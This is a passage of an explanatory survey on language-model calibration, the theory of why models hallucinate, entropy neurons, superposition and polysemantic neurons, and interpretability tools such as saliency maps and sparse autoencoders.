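Models that had gone through RLHF looked badly miscalibrated in the same study, but dividing their logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. The best-known example of calibration getting worse after post-training is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the post-trained version was less so. The two versions were equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tried.

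How closely probability matched accuracy also differed greatly between generations of models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was right 93 per cent of the time on US medical exam questions where it gave its answers an average probability of 0.96. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, was right 55 per cent of the time at a similar probability.

Training for reward raises a model's confidence because always giving the likeliest answer brings the most reward. Suppose answer A has a 70 per cent chance of being right, answer B has a 30 per cent chance, and a right answer scores 1 point. A model that gives A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time scores 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points on average, while a model that always gives A scores 0.7. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, whereas cross-entropy would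 have left it at 0.7, which is A's actual chance of being right.

### Open questions and written-out reasoning

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* tests this on open questions in more than 650 experiments, covering models from half a billion to about 70 billion parameters and four collections of trivia and mathematics questions. The experiments sampled 50 answers to each question and used the agreement among them as the measure of confidence. Base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Post-trained models were often overconfident.

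A comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B suggests that calibration depends on the loss function rather than on post-training as such, though this is a single family of models. The base model and a version trained on example conversations with the cross-entropy loss were better calibrated than a third version, which was trained further with direct preference optimization. That method raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, and its loss is not a proper loss.

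Training on tokens can calibrate whole answers because, as an earlier section argued, training makes all the easy reductions in loss. Suppose that on questions where 70 per cent of a base model's samples agree, the majority answer is right only 60 per cent of the time. Lowering the probability of every string that expresses the majority answer would then reduce the loss. But the model has to make this change from the first token on, so it can do so only if it can already compute how its answers will be distributed before writing any of them. That is plausible for a question about a capital city, but not for a long mathematics problem, where the answer depends on steps the model has yet to write.

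The theory therefore predicts that written-out reasoning can break calibration, and this happened on mathematics problems. Base models became underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common final answer was almost always right, but many samples ended in other answers. If 30 of 50 samples agree on an answer, the confidence is 0.6, which is far too low when that answer is almost certain to be right. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school-level problems, but they were overconfident on competition-level ones.

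In a more direct test, the researchers added a small set of weights to base models and trained those weights to predict the distribution of the model's final answers straight from the question. The models that could be trained to do this well were also better calibrated. This supports the proposed mechanism, but, as the paper acknowledges, it remains a conjecture that a model has learned this distribution in pretraining if the distribution is easy to learn.

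### The three measures compared

In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues took all three measures on the same task. Seven open models judged whether students' answers to science questions met a given criterion, yes or no. Stated confidence was a number from 1 to 10, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and agreement came from five samples. These are the average expected calibration errors (ECE):

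| Measure | Three smaller models (4–20 billion parameters) | Four larger models (70–120 billion) | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.197 | 0.142 | 0.166 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.240 | 0.221 | 0.229 |
| Token probability | 0.226 | 0.242 | 0.235 |

Stated confidence did best, and the stated confidence of GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, had the lowest average error of any model, 0.100. Agreement between samples did badly because all five gave the same verdict in 89.5 per cent of cases. That makes the average confidence about 0.97, but the verdicts were right only about 74 per cent of the time. This difference of 0.23 accounts for nearly all of the error.

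Stated confidence has less of an advantage in telling right verdicts from wrong ones. For the larger models, its AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.64 on the three collections of answers, and token probability scored higher on two of them. All these values are closer to guessing (0.5) than to perfect separation (1). If a school had used the larger models' stated confidence to decide which verdicts to accept without review, and wanted at most 10 per cent of those to be wrong, it could have accepted 31 per cent of the verdicts in one collection but only 4 per cent in another.

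The table mixes models that write out reasoning with models that don't, so it can't show how reasoning affects calibration. It also covers only one task, and the most capable commercial models of 2026 may behave differently.

Token probability can fail even more completely. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes in images and text, on 2,000 questions about photographs. The model's confidence, measured as the geometric mean of the token probabilities, was about 0.999 throughout, but only 55.6 per cent of its answers were right. Because the score hardly varied, it couldn't identify the wrong answers. The test used a compressed version of the model and a loose text match to decide which answers were correct, but neither is likely to explain the gap of 44 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

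Base models tend to be better calibrated than their post-trained versions, so *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) proposes using the base model to correct the post-trained model's confidence. The paper warns that better calibration may lead people to trust outputs that are still wrong.

### Why models guess

Good calibration does not prevent a language model from hallucinating, which means producing plausible but false statements. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that for some kinds of fact a calibrated base model has to hallucinate at a certain rate. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". They also argued that the way developers test models makes hallucinations persist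 after pretraining.

The first part concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data can predict. Suppose the training text contains many statements of people's birthdays, and 20 per cent of them are about people whose birthday it gives only once. By an old estimate due to Alan Turing, about 20 per cent of further statements of this kind would then concern people whose birthday the text never gave. For those people the model can do no better than pick one of 365 dates. If it produces text like its training text, which usually states a date, it will be wrong in nearly all of these cases. The theorem puts the error rate at no less than

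singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate here is 20 per cent, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. If δ = 0, the minimum error rate is about 8 per cent with a million examples and 18 per cent with 100 million, so the bound gets close to 20 per cent only when the training set is very large.

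δ is the difference between two shares for the texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability: their share of the training text and their share of the text the model generates. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the cross-entropy loss as the probabilities of all these texts are scaled up or down together. If δ isn't zero, rescaling them would lower the loss, so pretraining should make δ small.

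The second part of the argument is about tests. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model that is 60 per cent sure then expects 0.6 points from answering and none from "I don't know", and even a wild guess is worth more than abstaining. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability c of being right is then worth

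c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is above zero exactly when c is above t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so the model that is 60 per cent sure should expect to lose 3 points by answering.

The theorem allows a model to be truthful and still have reliable confidence. δ measures whether a model's text resembles its training text, at a single threshold, and even a model that gave all texts the same probability would have a δ of zero. A model that answered "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday would have a large δ, but its confidence in the answers it did give could still be perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

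The bound also doesn't cover many of the errors people complain about. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that appear repeatedly, such as the details of published books and articles, although invented references are a notorious problem. The bound doesn't cover arithmetic either. The later paper attributes some other errors to poor models. For instance, when asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time, whereas DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, correctly answered 1.

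The claim about tests has weaker support than the theorem. The scoring rules clearly reward guessing, but the paper includes no experiment that trains the same model under both kinds of scoring, and developers don't have to train for what public benchmarks reward. The Mistral comparison suggests that training on preferences can cause overconfidence without any benchmark, so new scoring rules might help less than Kalai and colleagues hope. They also concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too few categories for something like a biography, which can contain one false statement or many.

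### Neurons that set the confidence

Temperature scaling lowers a network's confidence from outside, by the same factor for every input. Some language models contain neurons that do something similar from inside, but the size of their effect depends on the text. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied these "entropy neurons" in the last layer of models with up to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2 and LLaMA2 7B. The neurons had puzzled earlier researchers because they have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits.

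The explanation is layer normalization, which rescales the final representation to a standard size just before the output layer. In a simplified example with three dimensions, normalization divides the representation by its length, and the output weights ignore the third dimension. Token A's logit is 10 times the second number in the normalized representation, and token B's is 10 times the first.

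| | Neuron off | Neuron on |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | (3, 4, 0) | (3, 4, 12) |
| Length | 5 | 13 |
| After normalization | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.23, 0.31, 0.92) |
| Logits of A and B | 8 and 6 | 3.1 and 2.3 |
| Probability of A | 0.88 | 0.68 |

The neuron adds a large number in a dimension that no logit depends on. This makes the representation longer, so normalization shrinks everything else. This has the same effect as a temperature of 13/5 = 2.6, and A remains the more probable token.

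In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 independent directions in the final representation have almost no influence on any logit, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those. To test the mechanism, the researchers fixed single neurons at their average activation and measured how much the loss changed, first normally and then with the scale of the normalization held constant. Holding the scale constant removed much of the effect on the loss for six entropy neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons.

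The researchers also gave the model passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The model's confidence rises sharply in the copy because the next token is easy to predict. When they capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average over the original passage, the entropy of the model's predictions in the copy fell by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been holding confidence down. On ordinary text, this neuron slightly raises the loss when the model's prediction is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Training with cross-entropy favors this trade-off because the loss penalizes confident mistakes so heavily.

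A second group, token frequency neurons, moves the output towards or away from each token's overall frequency in the training text. These frequencies are a reasonable fallback when the context gives little guidance. One of these neurons lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens, which works because the model on average predicts them more often than they occur.

These results all concern uncertainty about the next token. Stolfo and colleagues did not test whether the neurons respond to uncertainty about facts. The size of the effects also varied between models.

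Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a mechanism closer to doubt about facts. Using an attribution method described in a later section, the researchers found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote declining to answer and are active by default. Other features respond to familiar names and suppress these default features, so the model answers a question about Michael Jordan but declines one about an invented person. When the researchers switched on the familiar-name features for an invented person, the model made up an answer. They suggest that some hallucinations occur when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model has not learned the fact requested. The mechanism depends on how familiar the name is, which is only a rough guide to whether the answer will be right.

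## Why does a single neuron or weight rarely have a readable meaning?

Researchers can say what an entropy neuron does, but such units are exceptions. Anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight and record every activation exactly, but no one can tell from a typical weight, such as 0.37 between two hidden units of the digit network, what it contributes to recognizing a 3. There are several reasons for this, and some would remain even if each neuron had a single clear meaning.

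### Training rewards only the outputs

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the network's outputs. Suppose one network has a separate hidden unit for each loop and line of a digit, and another spreads the same information over all its units. If both give the same probabilities for every image, they have the same loss, so the loss doesn't steer gradient descent toward the network with separate units.

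The hidden units have no labels either, so a description such as "this unit detects loops" is a hypothesis someone forms after training, and it may be wrong.

### Different weights, same function

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, because the next layer adds up the same products in a different order. The 16 units in one hidden layer of the digit network can be arranged in 16!, or about 21 trillion, orders. With two such layers, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ arrangements of the same network. A unit keeps its role when it moves, so it can still have a meaning, but its position carries no information. Someone who works out what unit 7 does in one network has learned nothing about unit 7 in a network from another training run.

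The size of a weight isn't fixed either. The edge-detecting neuron in the first section had weights of 2, 2 and −3 and a bias of −1. Doubling all four numbers doubles its activation, because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). Halving its outgoing weights then leaves the network's output unchanged.

In a purely linear part of a network, the axes defined by individual units are arbitrary. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with two units and two features, A and B. At first each unit represents one feature, so A is the direction (1, 0) and B is (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees turns A into (0.71, 0.71) and B into (−0.71, 0.71). Both units now respond to both features, although the directions are still perpendicular. If the next layer's weights rotate in the same way, the network computes exactly what it did before.

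ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. It would change the rotated B from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), so the rotated network would compute something else. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a layer as having a privileged basis, meaning that its axes differ from other directions. The paper argues that asking what a single unit means only makes sense in a layer of this kind. The lists of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer have no privileged basis, so we have no reason to expect the 200th number in such a list to stand for anything. Even in a layer with a privileged basis, a single unit may not have a readable meaning.

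### A weight's effect depends on which units are on

In the exclusive-or network, the score for "the pixels differ" is h₁ − 2h₂, where h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). The weight from the first pixel to h₂ is 1. Raising it to 1.1 doesn't change the score when the pixel values are 0.3 and 0.2, because h₂ stays at 0. When the values are 0.9 and 0.8, h₂ is positive, and the same change lowers the score by 0.18.

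A brighter first pixel can count for or against "differ", because the score rises until the two pixel values add up to 1 and then falls.

In a deeper network, a weight affects the output through every path that connects them, and each path carries a signal only when all the ReLU units along it are on. The digit network's 32 hidden units have up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, on-off patterns. Each pattern has its own linear formula, so a weight's effect depends on the input.

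### Curve detectors

Some units do have a clear meaning. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that classifies ImageNet photographs. They found families of units in its early layers that respond to curves. Each unit in a family responds most strongly to a different orientation.

The companion article *Curve Detectors* examines one of these units, 3b:379. Nick Cammarata, one of its authors, sorted more than 800 images into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly each had activated the unit. The unit's activation differed clearly between his groups. The researchers also drew artificial curves, and the best activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations above its average. When they rotated an image that strongly activated one unit, that unit's activation fell and the activation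 of the unit for the next orientation rose.

All these tests concern what activates the unit. Olah and colleagues also examined the weights, and found that each curve detector adds up the outputs of simpler curve detectors at points along the curve and subtracts those with the opposite orientation. They then set weights by hand to do the same, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. This is stronger evidence than a set of matching images because it tests an explanation of how the unit works.

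The meaning of 3b:379 is still not perfectly clear. The unit activates in 11 per cent of cases, mostly weakly, and curves and imperfect curves account for only about 55 per cent of its total activation. The researchers attribute the rest to noise and labelling errors, and some of the images labelled "unrelated" did contain faint curves. They conclude that any second function must be rare. Barely visible changes to a curve can also shift the unit's activation by several standard deviations.

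InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs into categories, and units that detect curves formed because they helped with that task. According to the article, curve detection was not itself a training goal. So training can produce readable units, but only as a by-product.

### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated properties of the input. A well-known example, neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, responds to cats' faces, cats' legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share a subtle property, researchers generated images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, or shiny car fronts, rather than anything in between.

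Polysemantic neurons also make weights hard to read. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Some may be useful to the network and others harmful, and the weight is a compromise between them.

Neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rarer in language models than in image classifiers, according to Elhage and colleagues. In 2020, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 recognizable patterns per neuron in the part of a language model they examined. OpenAI later had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of about 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2. Only about 5,200 of the explanations accounted for around half or more of the variation in the neuron's activation. That figure also depends on GPT-4's skill at writing explanations,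 so it isn't a count of the neurons with a clear meaning.

Researchers who look only at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly can miss its other meanings. Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the AI company Conjecture cite a study of the language model BERT in which the inputs that most strongly activated a neuron suggested one simple concept, although the neuron encoded something more complex.

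Olah and colleagues found a case in InceptionV1 where polysemantic neurons form from one layer to the next. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, and has no pure car detector. Since the network had already separated cars from dogs, the mixing can't be due to an inability to tell them apart.

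Later layers can recover a feature from such a mixture by combining neurons. In an example from Black and colleagues, neuron A responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and neuron B to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose each outputs 1 when any of its features is present and 0 otherwise, and a later neuron computes ReLU(A + B − 1). A car wheel activates both A and B, so the later neuron outputs 1. A cat ear or a dumbbell activates only one of them, so it outputs 0. The later neuron can therefore detect wheels even though neither A nor B can do so alone. It is occasionally wrong, because a picture of a cat beside a dumbbell also activates both neurons.

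### Three features in two dimensions

Olah and colleagues call this way of storing features superposition. The term now usually means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, using overlapping directions.

The smallest example with a flat picture has three features and two units. Each feature gets a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two:

- Feature 1: (1, 0)
- Feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
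- Feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The representation is the sum of the directions of the active features. The next layer reads off a feature by taking the dot product of the representation with that feature's direction and applying ReLU.

| Active features | Representation | Dot products | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
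| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, ReLU removes the false readings of −0.5 and the result is exact. When two are active, the output shows the right features, but each at half strength. When all three are active, the representation is the same as for an empty input, so no method of reading could tell the two cases apart.

The units are polysemantic. The first helps represent all three features, with values of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the second helps represent features 2 and 3. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains that, in general, features can't each have their own neuron if there are more features than neurons.

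The arrangement works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is usually inactive. If each of the three is active in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, then only about 1 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active in half of inputs, that share rises to 57 per cent.

With more dimensions, the overlaps can be much smaller. For n directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the largest overlap (the size of the dot product) between any two is at least

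√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For three features in two dimensions this gives 0.5, which the 120-degree arrangement achieves. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions it gives only 0.03. Small overlaps still add up when many features are active. If 100 other features are active at full strength and each shifts a reading by 0.03 up or down at random, the total error is typically about 0.3, or 3 if they all shift it the same way. Shi and colleagues report that reading every combination of up to k active features accurately with a single linear map requires a width that grows nearly with the square of k.

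### When networks use superposition

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training produces superposition or whether it is only a mathematical possibility. They built toy models in which they knew the features because they had made them up. Each input is a list of n feature values. A value is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m numbers and then tries to reconstruct it:

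h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature, and Wᵀ, the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged, reads the features off again. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance of the feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The first experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network gave the five most important features perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in overlapping directions. The less important features shared dimensions first, and the most important ones shared only when the features were very sparse. Without the final ReLU, the network always kept only the five most important features.

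A calculation by Shi and colleagues shows why sparsity matters. Suppose one number has to store two features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. Storing the first and always reporting the second as 0 gives an average squared error of p. The alternative is to store the difference, h = f₁ − f₂, and read the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This fails only when both features are active, because h and both readings are then 0, so the average squared error is 2p². When p = 0.05, storing the difference reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005, but when p is above 0.5, it increases the error.

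In the same example, the best linear formula for predicting either feature from h accounts for only half of that feature's variance, however rare the features are. A poor result from a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that a layer lacks the feature.

Elhage and colleagues then varied the sparsity of both features and the importance of the second in a model with two features and one dimension. Depending on these settings, the network ignored the second feature, stored both in opposite directions, or used its only dimension for the second. It switched abruptly between these outcomes as the settings changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* infers that rare features are natural candidates for superposition in real networks, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference from other features.

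When all features were equally important, they settled into regular shapes. To identify these, the researchers computed how much of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. In the 120-degree example, D is 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3. In a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions, the values clustered at a few fractions:

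| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a box with one end twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Many of these shapes occupied separate sets of dimensions, so each feature interfered with only a few others. The researchers call the geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and suspect that some of it occurs only in the toy model. Features in real data differ in importance and frequency, which distorts the shapes.

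In the toy models, features that often occurred together tended to have perpendicular directions, while features that rarely did had directions that interfered with each other. This fits InceptionV1, which spreads a car signal over its dog neurons, because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same photograph.

In a further experiment, the researchers added a ReLU to the compressed layer to give it a privileged basis. With 10 features and 5 neurons, each neuron represented one feature when the features were dense, and neurons took on more features as the features became sparser. At intermediate sparsity, one network could contain both single-feature and multi-feature neurons. The same explanation can therefore cover a curve detector and a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

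Superposition also made the toy models more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial examples. If a feature's reading includes small contributions from many other features, an attacker can shift it a lot by changing each of them slightly. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to say how far this explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are good explanations that don't involve superposition.

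### Evidence from trained models

Researchers can count the features in a toy model, but nobody has a full list of those in a real network, so it is hard to prove that they outnumber the dimensions. The output layer of a language model is an exception, because it has to represent every token in a known vocabulary. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) treated tokens as features and measured the overlaps between their output weights in four families of models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the width of the model. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, a squared overlap of 1/768 corresponds to a typical overlap of about 0.036.

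Some overlap was unavoidable because these vocabularies are much larger than the models are wide. It is informative that the overlap is small and spread out, rather than a few thousand tokens having clean directions and the rest having none. But random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so the measurement doesn't show that training arranged the tokens' directions better than chance would. It also covers only tokens in the last layer, not the concepts in the hidden layers.

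Liu and colleagues also link superposition to the better performance of larger models. In their toy model, the loss from interference is inversely proportional to the width, so doubling the width halves the loss. In the real models, the part of the loss that depends on size was inversely proportional to the width raised to the power of 0.91, close to the toy model's power of 1. This agreement is suggestive, but wider models are usually deeper too, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not model what the intermediate layers do.

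The evidence is less direct for hidden layers. Researchers have found many directions with a clearer meaning than single neurons, often with sparse autoencoders (which the next section covers), and changing some of these directions alters the model's behavior. This supports the idea that directions are better units of description than neurons, but it doesn't establish that there are more features than dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact".

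### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can respond to several features even when the layer has room for all of them. In the 45-degree rotation, for example, two features share two units without overlapping. Shi and colleagues describe another case, which can arise by accident during training. Random starting weights may place several features closest to the same neuron, and penalties or noise that favor sparse activations can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues showed this in simplified models with at least as many neurons as features, and also observed it in trained ones.

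The task can also require mixing. A network can compute the product of two numbers, x and y, from the formula

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

Its hidden units would then respond to the sum and the difference of x and y. A researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find that every unit responds to both and might call the units polysemantic, even though the calculation needs the sum and the difference. Similarly, a neuron may track a single concept that people don't have, a possibility discussed in a later section.

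If the features are merely rotated, rotating them back gives each one its own axis, but no rotation can do that if there are more features than dimensions. We can't tell which case applies from a list of the things a neuron responds to, because the list includes neither the number of features in the layer nor the angles between them.

### Features that aren't single directions

Whether a network is using superposition depends on what counts as a feature. Some language models place the days of the week around a circle. If each day is a feature, the model has seven overlapping directions in two dimensions, which is superposition. There is no superposition if the day of the week is a single circular feature, because that feature takes up exactly two dimensions.

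Shi and colleagues cite evidence of other features that span several dimensions or lie along curves, but nobody has established how common they are. According to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, methods that break activations down into a few directions can still reveal the local structure of such features.

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature without committing to any. While writing, they had in mind a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. Under this definition, a real network would be an approximate, compressed version of a larger one with cleaner neurons, and the number of features in it would be hard to check because nobody has the larger network.

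### Polytopes as the unit of description

Black and colleagues argue that directions are an incomplete description of what a network represents because they ignore the nonlinearity. Scaling up a representation keeps its direction the same in that layer, but can switch units in later layers on or off and so change the direction there. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, InceptionV1 changed its answer to "cheetah". If the direction alone stood for "cougar", scaling should have strengthened that answer.

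They instead propose describing the network in terms of polytopes, the regions in which a ReLU network applies a single linear formula. Within a polytope, a direction therefore has a fixed effect. Neighboring polytopes differ only in whether one unit is on, and their formulas are usually similar. A feature would then be a group of nearby polytopes that transform their inputs in nearly the same way.

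They tested this idea on InceptionV1 and GPT-2. When they grouped nearby activations, most groups had a single meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA letters. Grouping inputs by their on-off patterns alone also brought similar meanings together. In InceptionV1, polytope boundaries were slightly but significantly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class.

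Another prediction was only partly right. If a direction changes its meaning at polytope boundaries, then the network's answer should change where a representation crosses many boundaries as researchers enlarge it. But the boundaries were densest when the researchers shrank the representation, and the answer often changed at large sizes, where there were few boundaries. The same experiments also found directions that kept mostly one meaning across many polytopes, as the simpler view predicts.

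Polytopes describe a ReLU network exactly, but their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and so far nobody has used them to break a representation into parts that a person could understand separately. Black and colleagues say they aren't sure the benefits of polytopes outweigh the drawbacks, but their objection to directions still applies. Even with a complete list of a layer's features, a person would have to add up the interference between the active ones to know which later units switch on, and for most combinations that requires running the network.

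## How much can interpretability tools recover?

Interpretability tools turn a network's numbers into claims that a person can understand. Some claims are about the input (these pixels raised the score for "bird"), some about a layer (this direction represents Texas), and some about the steps between input and output. Plausible claims are easy to produce and may be wrong, so trust in a tool should depend on the tests it has passed.

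### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which pixels of an image affected the prediction. The simplest one comes from running backpropagation all the way down to the pixels. For an input x and the logit z_c of class c, the map is

E(x) = ∂z_c / ∂x

For each pixel, this map gives the rate at which the logit would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. In the exclusive-or network, the map for pixel values of 0.3 and 0.2 is (1, 1), because brightening either pixel raises the score for "the pixels differ". For 0.9 and 0.8, it is (−1, −1).

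Derivatives describe only small changes, so an important pixel can look irrelevant. Suppose a logit rises one for one with a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 0.8 the derivative is zero, although turning the pixel black would lower the logit by 0.5. A variant called integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight path from a baseline, such as an all-black image, to the actual image, and multiplies the average by the change in the pixel. Here the derivative is 1 for five eighths of the path and 0 for the rest, so the pixel gets 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which matches the drop in the logit. Another variant, guided backpropagation, sets negative derivatives to zero as they pass backward through each ReLU. GradCAM takes derivatives with respect to the feature maps in the last convolutional layer rather than the pixels.

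Such maps can look sensible without explaining what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't depend on how the maps look. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones, from the output layer downwards, and compares the maps before and after. Random weights destroy what the network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change. The plain derivative maps and the GradCAM maps did change. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same in every network and image collection tested, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple formula that involves no trained network.

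With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The outline remains because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. If the picture is a white digit on black and the baseline is black, every background pixel gets zero whatever the weights are, so even a random network produces a map in the shape of the digit.

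Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorize. The guided backpropagation maps for these networks still marked most of the digit as evidence for its class. An analyst who saw only such a map could easily mistake it for a good explanation.

Researchers now use the randomization tests fairly routinely. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field, describes both tests. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) each present a newer method and report that its maps change when the weights do. But the tests are easy to pass, because a map only has to depend on the weights in some way, even the wrong way. Even a correct map shows only where the relevant pixels are. If it highlights a dog's face, it doesn't show whether the network responded to the shape of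 the ears, the texture of the fur or both.

### Sparse autoencoders

To find out what a network represents, researchers have to look at the hidden layers, where single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. If the cause is superposition, the layer's features are overlapping directions, and the task is to find those directions without knowing in advance what they are. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to do this. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the layer it analyzes. For a representation h, it computes

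f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

and training minimizes

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is small when ĥ is close to h. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. The number λ sets the balance between them. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary of directions. Each column has length 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking f and lengthening the columns.

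Getting from activations to named features takes several steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the language model and record one layer's activations for each token.
2. Train the autoencoder on these activations.
3. For each hidden unit of the autoencoder, collect passages that activate it strongly and some that activate it weakly. (Researchers call these units features too, although whether they match the model's own features is the point at issue.)
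4. Have a person or another language model write a short label that fits the passages.
5. Check the label, for instance by using it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied it to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and found features for things as specific as the Golden Gate Bridge. These results made sparse autoencoders the most popular tool in the field for a while.

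The training loss causes some of the autoencoders' problems. Suppose a feature's true activation is 1 and the penalty's weight, λ, is 0.2. The loss (1 − f)² + 0.2f is lowest at f = 0.9, so the autoencoder understates the activation by a tenth. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest activations.

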